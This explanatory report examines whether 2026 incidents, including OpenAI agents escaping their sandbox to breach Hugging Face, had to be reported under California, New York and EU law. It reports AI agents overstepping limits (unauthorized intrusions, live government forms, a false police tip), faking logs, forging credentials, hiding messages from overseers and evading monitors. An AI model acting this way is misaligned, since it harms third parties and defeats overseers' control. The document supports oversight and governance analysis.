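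The agents found flaws in Artifactory and exploited them to reach the internet. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test, and broke in using previously unknown flaws in its software and login credentials they had found online. No human had told them to attack another company. OpenAI (2026) said the models had gone to extreme lengths for "a rather narrow testing goal".

An unreleased research prototype, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, drove most of the attack. OpenAI said it had never intended to release this model. Agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, played a smaller part.

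| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices an agent using a hidden message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| July 5 | OpenAI finds that agents have taken administrator-level control of Artifactory, and shuts it down |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| July 8 | Agents regain internet access |
| July 9 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol |
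| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses an attack by an unidentified AI agent system |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its own agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI takes responsibility in public |

The agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described unauthorized access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but reported no sign of tampering with the public models on its platform. Hugging Face had already reported the attack to law enforcement, without knowing whose models were responsible. Neither company has reported any injuries.

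### Why three of California's four categories don't fit

Arnold and Llerena checked whether the breach met the state definition within days of OpenAI's announcement. They ruled out the three categories that require actual harm.

The weights category fails whatever the agents copied, because nobody was hurt.

The catastrophic-harm category fits this type of event quite well, since it covers cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. But the damage was far less than $1 billion. OpenAI would have had to report under this category only if a much smaller harm were enough, which is the less natural reading of the law.

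OpenAI did not have to report the breach as a loss of control, the category most people would expect to apply, because the law also requires death or bodily injury. That would be true even if OpenAI had conceded that it lost control completely. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the breach a "warning shot" about the possibility of loss-of-control incidents. But at a California Assembly hearing on August 10, OpenAI's representative, John Lindsay, declined to classify the breach while the investigation continued. He said "loss of control" had technical and legal meanings that depended on several factors, such as whether humans could contain the model's actions.

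### Did the agents deceive OpenAI?

That leaves the deception category, which requires no harm but does require that a model deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring.

In July, Arnold and Llerena thought this was arguable. The models had bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen answers, which looks like cheating. But they might have been using every available means to solve the task, and the public did not know whether the models had tried to hide what they were doing.

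More evidence came out in late August. Mission Local, citing an independent investigation by the AI evaluator METR, reported that some agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. OpenAI's technical report also describes agents forging an administrator's credentials and storing their own file under a trusted file's name.

Faked logs are the best evidence of deception, because a developer relies on logs to find out what its models did. Forged credentials are weaker evidence because they fool software, and OpenAI could argue that this is ordinary hacking, not deception "against the frontier developer".

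Why the agent faked its logs also matters. If it altered its log to hide the break-in, it was subverting OpenAI's monitoring. If it did so only to get a better test score, it deceived OpenAI about its performance, which may not be enough to require a report.

There is also good evidence that many agents weren't hiding what they were doing. They discussed the attack openly in their chains of thought, the written reasoning a model produces as it works, and some noted that it was probably unauthorized. OpenAI says its current system for monitoring this reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, but the company had not been running it on these tests. Still, the law does not require every agent to be deceptive, so a few faked logs could satisfy this condition even if hundreds of other agents were candid.

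### Does the exclusion for evaluations apply?

Some press coverage said OpenAI did not have to report the breach because it happened during a test. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* said the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

That reading is too broad. The exclusion covers deception in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and OpenAI designed this one to measure hacking skills inside a closed environment, not to elicit deception. As far as Arnold and Llerena knew, OpenAI had not contemplated an attack on a real company. They concluded that the breach arguably falls outside the exclusion, which is the better reading.

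Some of the related behavior happened during training runs in May, when agents first left messages for one another in Artifactory. Because those runs were not evaluations, any deception in them would be even harder to exclude from reporting, although OpenAI would still have to judge how dangerous it was.

### Did the breach show a greater risk of catastrophe?

Arnold and Llerena thought the hardest condition to meet was that the deception must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. They wrote that better hacking skills raise the possible consequences of a model's actions, but that most improvements in AI do too. The breach caused limited financial harm and no physical injury, so it seemed far from a mass-casualty event.

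OpenAI's later statements and actions strengthen the opposite argument, because they will make it difficult for the company to call the increase in risk immaterial. In August, it wrote that highly capable agents could now get around technical controls and "take dangerous actions that no human directed" unless developers had proper safeguards. It paused some training and kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) on hold.

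OpenAI could reply that it was guarding against more break-ins, not a catastrophe. It could also point out that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when it repeated the test with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. That result is reassuring about ChatGPT, but less so about the laboratory, where those safeguards were missing. California's law gives risks in the laboratory just as much weight.

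It is also uncertain whether the prototype was a frontier model. OpenAI has since described it as "comparable in scale" to GPT-5.6 Sol, which makes it more likely that both models were on the same side of California's computing threshold. But "scale" could refer to model size rather than the computing power used in training. Sol's involvement would not necessarily be enough, because the model that did the deceiving must itself be a frontier model.

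OpenAI had to report only if all of these conditions were met, and that matters more than the weakness of any one of them. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 70 percent chance each that the agents' conduct counts as deception, that it falls outside the exclusion, and that it shows enough added risk. If these chances are independent, the probability that OpenAI had to report is about 34 percent, before considering the computing threshold.

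If OpenAI discovered a critical safety incident on July 20, it had 15 days to report it, until August 4. But OpenAI may not have known about the faked logs by July 20, so the 15 days might have started later, when it found evidence of the deception.

### Did OpenAI file a report with California?

No public record shows that OpenAI filed a critical safety incident report with Cal OES, the state agency that receives these reports, and the agency's testimony suggests that OpenAI did not file one.

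At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, asked whether the state's reporting portal had received any reports. Jonathan Snow, the deputy director for homeland security at Cal OES, did not give a number. He said his office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic and that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold", according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). He had earlier testified that the state knew of the recent AI incidents through the companies' voluntary public disclosures.

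In his answer, Snow didn't say which threshold he meant. Bauer-Kahan then listed several possibilities, including computing power, 50 casualties and $1 billion in damage. Neither of them mentioned the deception category, where OpenAI's position is weakest. The hearing took place 16 days before OpenAI published its technical report and METR published its findings. In September, after both were published, a Cal OES spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". The statement is true, but it doesn't address whether this incident was reportable.

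OpenAI could have filed confidentially, since the state publishes only yearly totals. KQED reported that OpenAI told Bloomberg it had been in touch with law enforcement and other government authorities, but the reported statement did not name Cal OES. Cal OES might also have received some information later through the quarterly summaries of internal-use risk described on its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. But such a summary would not show that OpenAI considered the breach a critical safety incident.

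Cal OES may not make the final decision. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has opened an investigation into the breach, and only his office can bring a case for penalties under SB 53.

### New York's law and the bills that might have applied

OpenAI had no duty to report to New York, because the RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois's law was not in force either. If the RAISE Act had applied in July, the same four categories would have raised the same doubts. The main difference would have been a shorter deadline. If OpenAI had reason to believe on July 20 that a critical safety incident had occurred, a report would have been due by July 23.

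Earlier versions of both states' laws would have been much more likely to cover the breach. New York's June 2025 bill covered unrequested behavior and failures of controls if they gave evidence of any increase in risk, and the breach involved both. California's July 2025 bill covered deception whether or not it showed a greater risk of catastrophe. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that he believed his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach if Newsom had not vetoed it.

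### Was it a serious incident under EU law?

The EU AI Act's list of harms gives little basis for a report. LawAI considers serious harm to property the only plausible category, because EU law does not treat Hugging Face as critical infrastructure and no public information suggests a sufficiently serious violation of fundamental rights. It adds that "property" in this part of the act appears to mean physical objects, which the agents did not damage.

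Counting data as property would only slightly strengthen the case that OpenAI had to report the breach. The agents mostly copied Hugging Face's data and did not destroy it. They changed one private code repository, but the change never reached the company's products. Hugging Face had to spend money rebuilding servers and replacing credentials, but that is closer to a cleanup cost than to a loss of property.

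The fundamental-rights category would matter more if the agents had taken personal data. When Hugging Face disclosed the attack, it was still checking whether the breach had affected customers' data. At the August hearing, Lindsay said OpenAI had found no evidence of broad access to such data.

The Commission's guidelines offer a more direct basis for requiring a report, because they extend the duty to serious cybersecurity breaches. Their mention of self-exfiltration suggests that a model can be the attacker. LawAI finds further support in the Code of Practice, which lists cyber offenses by models among the systemic risks that companies must address. The Code also requires a report if a model's "involvement" led to a serious breach, and a model that carries out an attack is clearly involved.

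The argument is convincing, particularly for a signatory such as OpenAI. Even if the guidelines covered only attacks on AI companies, OpenAI might have had to report, because its agents attacked OpenAI too. They took control of Artifactory, broke out of their sandbox into the virtual machine that hosted it and, by July 19, had full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. In doing so, they breached the infrastructure on which the models ran. The guidelines' wording is not limited to the systems that store a model's weights, though OpenAI could object that they are mainly about those systems.

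The incident would also meet most definitions of a serious cybersecurity breach. LawAI cites the number of agents (about 1,200, of which some 700 joined the attack) and their success in getting around the controls that separated them from the internet and from each other.

### When should OpenAI have told the AI Office?

OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach on July 20, so under the Code's five-day deadline, a report would have been due by July 25.

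But OpenAI knew about a smaller breach earlier. On June 27, its staff traced suspicious activity in Artifactory to the same hacking test, and on July 5 they found that the service had been compromised at the administrator level. If that compromise was already a serious breach, the report was due by July 10, the day before the agents got into Hugging Face's production systems.

OpenAI could argue that the earlier breach was not serious, since it affected only an internal service that the company shut down the same day. It could also argue that the act did not yet apply, because neither model was on the market on July 5. According to OpenAI, the leaders handling the response did not understand the significance of the agents' message board at the time, although the company accepts that some early signals should have led to a faster response. A reporting duty that starts when a company becomes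 aware of an incident works poorly if one team has seen the warning signs and another is handling the incident.

### Could a released model bring in an unreleased one?

The EU analysis above holds only if the act covered at least one of the models. The prototype on its own is a difficult case. OpenAI never planned to put it on the market, so neither the market-only reading nor the middle position would cover it. Apollo Research's argument could cover it only if staff had used it in the EU for something other than purely scientific research. OpenAI says that only a few people used the prototype, for internal research. OpenAI trained it partly to improve persistence and cooperation between agents, which sounds more like product development than pure science, but that does not show that anyone used it in the EU.

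OpenAI might also have had a duty to report under the Commission's view that further training does not create a new model. If OpenAI built the prototype from the same pretraining run as Sol, the two could count as a single model, which was on the market from July 9. OpenAI described the prototype as comparable in scale to Sol, but that doesn't establish whether they share a pretraining run.

GPT-5.6 Sol is an easier case because OpenAI had released it by the time the agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems on July 11. It was still unreleased when they regained internet access on July 8, so whether it was "on the market" before the incident depends on when the incident began. The break-in is the better starting point because it is the breach of another company that OpenAI would have to report. Under the middle position, which also covers development, the exact date hardly matters.

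The Commission would regard the Sol in the test as the same model as the Sol on sale, even though it ran with fewer safeguards. OpenAI might argue otherwise, but its argument would be weak. LawAI notes that the act itself requires companies to test their models adversarially. Running such a test therefore can't take a model outside the act.

LawAI then uses Sol to bring in the prototype. Its argument has three steps:

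1. The act covered Sol, so OpenAI had to report a serious incident to which Sol had contributed.
2. Sol did not have to be the main cause, because both the act and the Code include incidents to which a model leads "indirectly".
3. OpenAI had to provide the "relevant information" about the incident, and a report that left out the model behind most of the attack would be missing the most relevant part.

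The second step depends on what Sol did. OpenAI's technical report describes a Sol agent that repeated one of the attack techniques and ran its own code on another Hugging Face server. A different Sol agent copied part of a private dataset into a public one. Others used the shared message board. These actions contributed to the breach, though much of it would have happened without them.

It would be artificial for OpenAI to report Sol's small intrusion and leave out the prototype's large one, because the agents shared credentials and techniques. One Sol agent used a stolen credential that it had found on the message board. Investigators could not explain what Sol did without explaining where it got the credentials and techniques it used.

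The mixed-model argument therefore works on these facts, but it makes the reporting duty depend on which models OpenAI happened to be testing. If OpenAI had tested only the prototype that week, Hugging Face could have suffered almost the same attack, but the case for requiring a report would have been far weaker.

### What OpenAI's notice to the AI Office shows

OpenAI informed the AI Office about the breach, according to LawAI. That is consistent with a legal duty but does not prove one, because the AI Office also encourages voluntary reports. OpenAI had little to lose by reporting, since it had already taken responsibility in public. Deccan Chronicle's *US State Launches Probe into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* reports that OpenAI also promised to give its technical report to "relevant government authorities" in general, so its openness was not limited to places where it had a duty.

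The notice would be stronger evidence if OpenAI had filed it expressly as a serious incident report under Article 55. Even then, it would show only how OpenAI's lawyers saw the matter, or how much risk they wanted to take. A company that is unsure whether it must report an incident has good reason to do so when the incident is already public. A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI made no formal report of an earlier incident that its agents caused on the software registry RubyGems in May. This suggests that OpenAI did not consider every attack by its agents reportable, but the two incidents differed in more than one way.

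The Commission could not yet fine anyone in July. By October, the AI Office had sent OpenAI a formal request for information about the breach, after concluding that the documents OpenAI had volunteered were not enough. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes reporting by Euronews, quotes the Commission's executive vice-president, Henna Virkkunen, describing such requests as enforcement of the act. The AI Office evidently believes it has authority over OpenAI's conduct in this case. But *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers still dispute how far the act reaches. A request for information also does not settle whether OpenAI had to report the breach.

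## How did authorities learn of the other testing incidents of 2026?

Authorities mostly learned of the year's other incidents weeks or months late. Some heard from the developer, which contacted them voluntarily, and others found out after outside researchers had worked out what happened. EU officials have confirmed a formal incident report in only one of the cases below, in which OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki. California relied on the companies' public disclosures.

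In the table, "by" marks the latest possible date.

| Case | Stage and outside effect | Event | Detection | Who heard, and when | Did a law clearly require a report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: RubyGems | Research tasks; flood of packages, sign-ups paused | May | Registry saw an attack on May 12; outside researchers tied it to OpenAI in September | Public, by September 12; no formal report to the AI Office | No; possible EU breach |
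| OpenAI: German wiki | Research tasks; at least 17,000 posts on a dormant site | Spring | Outside researchers, by September 4; OpenAI's leaders reportedly knew weeks earlier | Public, September 4; European Commission, date undisclosed | No |
| OpenAI: Australian health portal | Internal training and evaluation; access to non-public files | June 19 | OpenAI, by August 12 | Services Australia, September 10 | No; possible EU breach, but an internal-only model |
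| Anthropic: four intrusions | Security tests; access to real systems | Between January and July | Anthropic, three by July 30 and one in August | Public, July 30 and September 9; affected parties, by September 9 | No; possible EU breach |
| Anthropic: British test | Government-run security test; real people and organizations affected | By August 4 | UK AI Security Institute | The institute ran the test; public, August 4 | No; possible EU breach |
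| Anthropic: visa forms | Testing; 20 applications on a live government site | May and August | Anthropic, by October 9 | Agencies and White House, by October 9 | No |
| Anthropic: police tip | Testing; false lead in a murder case | July 18 | Anthropic, late September | Philadelphia police, October 7 | No |
| Meta | Testing; entry into another company's systems | By August | By August | Public, August | No; possible EU breach |
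| Google | Testing; entry into three companies' systems | By September | By September | Public, September | No; possible EU breach |

### RubyGems and the German wiki

RubyGems is a public registry where Ruby programmers download shared code. On May 12, a member of its security team announced a major attack, without naming an attacker, and said the registry had paused new sign-ups. Four months later, three outside researchers linked the attack to OpenAI. *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (Willison, 2026) summarizes their evidence. Many of the packages in the attack had "oai" in the name or the author details, and the code looked like a language model's work. The packages also fetched files with the same tricks as agents that OpenAI had already acknowledged as its own.

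Many packages misused a documentation service to copy public data from British government websites. The agents also tried to exploit a flaw to steal API keys, the secret codes that give a program access to an online service. It is unclear whether they got any. RubyGems fixed the flaw more than two months later.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack*, reported that 2,000 packages flooded RubyGems and that OpenAI said the agents' tasks were benign. If so, nobody had told the agents to attack anything. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, by contrast, were taking a hacking test, though nobody had told them to attack a real company. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Investigates Report Linking AI Agents to RubyGems Attack*, reported that OpenAI was still investigating the RubyGems incident in mid-September.

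The researchers said OpenAI had never told RubyGems that its agents were responsible. Willison saw two possible explanations: OpenAI could not find the attack in its own logs, even after the Hugging Face incident, or it had found the attack and decided not to contact the registry. Deadlines under the EU's Code of Practice run from the day a company becomes aware of its model's involvement, so none had started if OpenAI didn't know. If it did know, and the attack was a serious cybersecurity breach, the five-day deadline might have passed long before September.

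The same researchers and a colleague had published their findings about the wiki on September 4. OpenAI's agents had used it for two months to pass messages to one another. The researchers found roughly 17,000 posts on the site, DSEwiki, which is for German software developers and had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). They rebuilt the deleted pages from the site's edit history. On September 5, OpenAI confirmed the incident and acknowledged that it had not disclosed what happened.

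It is less clear when OpenAI found out. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, none of the monitoring in place caught the takeover, but the article also cites a Reuters claim that OpenAI's leaders knew weeks before they said anything. Both could be true if staff found the posts later while searching old records. If the takeover counted as a serious incident, leaders who knew in mid-August would have had to report it under the Code before the end of the month, or in early September for categories with longer deadlines.

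It is doubtful that the Code required OpenAI to report the takeover. Nobody stole anything, and nobody has shown any measurable harm. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* concluded that the takeover doesn't fall under the Code's reporting deadline for security breaches or the one for serious harm. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report but would not say when, and neither OpenAI nor the Commission has said which obligation the report was meant to meet. OpenAI may have filed it as a precaution, since the story was already public.

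### The Australian health portal

The Australian case is the best documented because the government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about it in parliament in November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from these documents.

Early on June 19, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from a health agency. It then retrieved both public and non-public data from a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by August 12, after a review of billions of past training and evaluation runs.

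On September 10, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address meant for security tip-offs from the public. The agency's staff saw the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the vulnerability on September 15. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it nine days after the email arrived.

OpenAI therefore took up to 54 days to notice the incident and at least 29 more to tell the agency. A legal deadline would have shortened only the second delay. If California's 15-day period had applied from August 12, the report would have been due on August 27, 69 days after the event.

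Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the incident public on September 23. Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) reported that his deputy, Richard Marles, called the delay "utterly unacceptable" but the impact relatively minor, because the agent had reached aggregated statistics and no individual's medical data. A government taskforce is examining whether anyone broke Australian law and whether the law is adequate for such incidents.

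Whether this was a hack is also in some doubt. *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Martin, 2026) reports that a review of archived versions of the site found that the portal's own code directed visitors to a page that required no login. The agent may simply have followed the site's directions. But OpenAI told the agency by email that the model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions, had read parts of its internal files and had created a small test file on it. By late September, neither OpenAI nor the agency had released the agent's logs, which could settle the question.

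OpenAI apologized in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) for the access, which happened during internal training and evaluation, and for its handling of the response. Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reported that the model was for internal use only and lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public products.

### Intrusions during security tests

Anthropic found its first three intrusions by searching about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model wrote and did) from cybersecurity tests in which the model might have had internet access. It disclosed them on July 30, but the search had missed some transcripts. Anthropic found the missing transcripts in August, while collecting material for METR, and discovered a fourth intrusion in them. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into a real system in January.

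Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) attributes all four incidents to tests that the same outside partner had built. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic said it had notified all affected parties.

In a follow-up letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, members of Congress asked whether anyone at Anthropic or the security firm Irregular had noticed unusual activity in the tests before July 23. They also asked who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing the network logs. Anthropic's reply to an earlier letter had not addressed this. The logs matter because a record of outgoing connections could have exposed the error without anyone reading a transcript.

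In a separate case, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute deliberately left internet access on, as was its practice at the time. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). This is the only case in the table in which a public authority didn't depend on anyone else to find out, because it was running the test.

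Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests. CNN reported Meta's case in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026), and The Indian Express reported Google's in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

### Visa applications and a false police tip

On October 9, Anthropic disclosed a group of milder incidents, some on websites run by US federal, state and local agencies. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes one test in which a model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted it there.

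It did this 20 times. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) dates one application to May and the other 19 to August. The department had processed none of them when the episode came to light. If someone had noticed the May application at the time, Anthropic could probably have prevented the rest.

In another test, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The tip arrived on July 18 through a public website, according to Mitchell's *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reported that the model claimed to remember someone who matched the description and left the name and contact fields blank. Police would have had little chance of tracing an anonymous tip to a laboratory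 test, so in practice only Anthropic could discover what had happened, which it did in late September.

Anthropic told Philadelphia police about the false homicide tip on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). That was 81 days after its AI sent the tip but probably no more than about two weeks after Anthropic discovered it. The tip doesn't seem to have diverted police resources, though the department criticized the delay.

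Anthropic briefed the White House and notified every agency involved. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says these cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the earlier intrusions.

### No clear deadline for harmless events

None of these incidents clearly required a report under the laws then in force. Most fall well outside California's law. There are no reported injuries and no sign of damage close to $1 billion, which leaves only the deception category. That category requires a model to have deceived its own developer in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely, and the published accounts, which mostly describe models misusing outside websites, don't show that.

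EU law is more likely to cover the intrusions, because a model that enters another company's systems without permission may have caused a serious cybersecurity breach, as in the Hugging Face incident. The same doubts apply, including whether the act covered the model before release. Coverage is even more doubtful in the Australian case, because OpenAI used that model only in-house.

The visa applications and the police tip probably weren't breaches, because the models used public forms. The police tip also involved Haiku 4.5, which was already a commercial product, so the EU's unsettled questions about unreleased models didn't affect that case. Neither incident led to a listed harm, so no reporting deadline began.

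This is arguably the right result, because twenty incomplete visa forms do not call for an emergency report to a regulator, and an office that received a report for every misdirected form would soon stop reading them carefully. But Philadelphia detectives needed to know that a lead was false, and Services Australia needed to know that its server had a vulnerability, however small the effect had been so far. The AI incident laws send reports to a regulator or emergency agency, so a company could comply fully without ever telling the organization whose website its model had misused.

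### A deadline that starts at discovery

The deadlines in California, New York and the Code of Practice start only once the company knows, or has good reason to believe, that an incident has occurred. This makes sense for a rule meant to make companies disclose what they know, but it does little to shorten the longest delays in the table, which came before the company knew of the incident.

A discovery rule also gives companies a reason not to look for incidents. A company that searches its old transcripts thoroughly may have more incidents to report, while one that never looks can truthfully say that no deadline has started. The Code partly corrects this by requiring signatories to look for incidents. California requires large developers to describe how they identify critical safety incidents, but largely lets them choose the method. Counting the deadline from the event itself would not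 solve the problem, because it would punish companies for missing incidents they could not reasonably have detected.

Even a company that is willing to search for incidents can leave some to be found later. After the fourth intrusion came to light, Anthropic widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan flagged. The search found the same four intrusions, and in September Anthropic reported no others of similar or worse severity. The company detected the police tip, which was less serious, only later that month.

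A model that checks another model's records could also miss an incident because the transcript is misleading or because the reviewer shares the first model's faults. The policy memo *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) warns in its summary that reinforcement learning gives models an incentive to mislead testers and incident investigators, and that science lacks reliable ways to minimize this. However, companies have few alternatives to automated review because there are millions of transcripts to read.

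### What OpenAI says it now monitors and discloses

The best way to detect incidents sooner is to monitor models while they run. METR reported in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) that two researchers from METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's internal monitoring for three weeks and found several ways for an agent to avoid it. METR also reported that reinforcement learning runs had no monitoring when the testing began. OpenAI wrote in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) that it now monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

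That would catch problems at the stage where the Australian breach happened, if the model is capable enough and the monitor works. Some risk remains because of the capability limit, since a fairly weak model can still send a false tip. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, also told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on October 6 that the company had introduced measures to prevent a repeat, according to Pearlman (2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*).

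OpenAI had promised rules for disclosure after the wiki story broke, and it published them on September 16 as OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Under this voluntary framework, any employee can flag a suspected case of misalignment for the safety and alignment teams to review. The reviewers then choose one of three tracks, which Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe:

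- Ready for disclosure: OpenAI publishes a report within six business days.
- Minor investigation: it publishes within 12 business days.
- Larger investigation: publication takes longer, generally because the case is complex and involves third parties.

An employee who argues for making a case public and loses can take it to senior leaders. OpenAI says it will favor transparency even when it is unsure how much an incident matters, which makes the framework much broader than any of the laws. It covers misbehavior that harmed nobody, which was the main gap the wiki had exposed.

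The framework is weakest for incidents like the Australian one. Cases that involve outside organizations generally go on the slowest track, and security or legal obligations can delay the details further. The delay makes sense because publishing a vulnerability before the owner has fixed it could invite more attacks. OpenAI may issue an early notice, but it has not promised to do so. The timetable is also for publication, which is a poor substitute for promptly calling the agency whose server is exposed.

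OpenAI published descriptions of six incidents along with the framework, and several resemble Case B, in which a model in training tampers with its monitoring. An unreleased model in the Astra family wrote context summaries, the notes a model uses to continue a long task, that included instructions to ignore developer messages. OpenAI found 27 such summaries. During the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, models tried to conceal mistakes and invented missing historical data. In another case, a model searched public code for exposed API keys and fabricated earnings figures when it could not find the real ones.

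Some of this looks like deception of the developer, but little of it would meet California's other conditions. Invented earnings figures hardly subvert a company's controls or show a greater risk of catastrophe. The notes about ignoring developer messages come closer, since they could weaken the company's control over later steps of a task. Even so, OpenAI could reasonably argue that they don't meet the risk condition. The public knows about these cases because OpenAI chose to publish them. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the industry still had no common framework with explicit disclosure standards.

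Some of the six cases also seem to have gone unnoticed for a while. OpenAI describes them as behavior it had observed in the previous six months, but Fried and Sabin date the earliest to October 2025, nearly a year before publication. If both are right, OpenAI found at least one of them more than four months after it happened.

### Why the cases don't give a rate

Nobody can tell from these incidents how often models misbehave before release, or which company has the worst record. The table includes only disclosed cases, and a company that searches hundreds of millions of transcripts will find more incidents than one that searches none. OpenAI's and Anthropic's long lists may reflect less careful testing, more thorough searches, greater candor or some mixture of these, while a developer with no known incidents may have had none or may not have looked for them. Matias and Zhang note that after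 the Hugging Face breach, developers quickly identified similar incidents that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed.

Even the disclosed cases are hard to count, because the 20 visa applications could be counted as one incident or 20, and the nine British test runs as one or nine. The count would also omit any confidential reports to California.

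## What else must developers tell regulators about unreleased models?

Large developers must send regulators some information about unreleased models even when no incident has occurred. California requires them to submit regular summaries of their assessments of the risks from using their models internally, and New York will require the same from January 1, 2027. In the EU, companies must notify the Commission when a model reaches the systemic-risk threshold, and signatories of the Code of Practice also send the AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model they release. These documents can contain warning signs that no incident definition covers, but they may arrive months after the event, and the company largely decides how much detail to include.

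*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) cites such warning signs at Anthropic, which accidentally trained models against their own chains of thought at least twice. The errors affected Claude Mythos Preview and two other models. If training penalizes what a model writes in its reasoning, the model may learn to leave things out, which makes monitors that read the reasoning less reliable. The errors alone fit none of the incident definitions, since they hurt nobody and breached no system. Anthropic disclosed the Mythos error in a risk report and was unsure how much it had changed the model's reasoning.

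### California's summaries of internal-use risk

Under section 22757.12(d) of SB 53, a large frontier developer must send Cal OES a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from the "internal use" of its frontier models. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer chooses another reasonable schedule, which it only has to tell Cal OES about in writing.

The law requires little beyond that sentence. Kwon and Casper point out that it requires summaries, not the test results, methods or logs behind them. Charnock and colleagues note that it does not specify what a company should disclose about its internal models. A summary could presumably be a page long and cover several models. It only has to address catastrophic risk, so a company could leave out, for example, a model that repeatedly deletes its engineers' files.

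The phrase "internal use" may exclude training. The California Legislature listed use and development separately in its definition of catastrophic risk, which suggests they are different activities. A company could therefore argue that it doesn't have to summarize a risk seen only in training. That argument gets weaker once staff start to use the model, because a sensible assessment of that use would consider how the model behaved in training.

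Three months is also long compared with the period before release. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for 42 days before the company announced it. A randomly timed quarterly deadline would have about a 46 percent chance of falling within those 42 days, so the first summary to cover such a model would reach the state after the announcement slightly more often than not.

An earlier version of the bill would have made the assessments public. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the bill's author replaced public disclosure with confidential summaries and dropped a requirement for independent audits that would have begun in 2030. An auditor might have been able to compare what a company told the state with the company's own test results.

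### The published framework

Large developers must also publish a safety framework, and several of its required topics concern unreleased models. The company has to describe how it:

- assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight
- reviews its risk assessments and safeguards before it decides to use a model "extensively internally"
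- protects the weights of unreleased models from theft or alteration, whether by insiders or outsiders.

A company must follow its own framework, and a large developer that doesn't can be fined up to $1 million per violation. Suppose a company commits in its framework to testing a new model for sabotage before more than 100 employees can use it. If the company skips the test, it has broken the law, even if the model behaves perfectly.

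But the law doesn't require any company to commit to that test. Delaney and colleagues note that the law sets no minimum standard for a company's plan. It also leaves "extensively" undefined, as Kwon and Casper observe, so a company might argue that months of use by one research team did not require a review.

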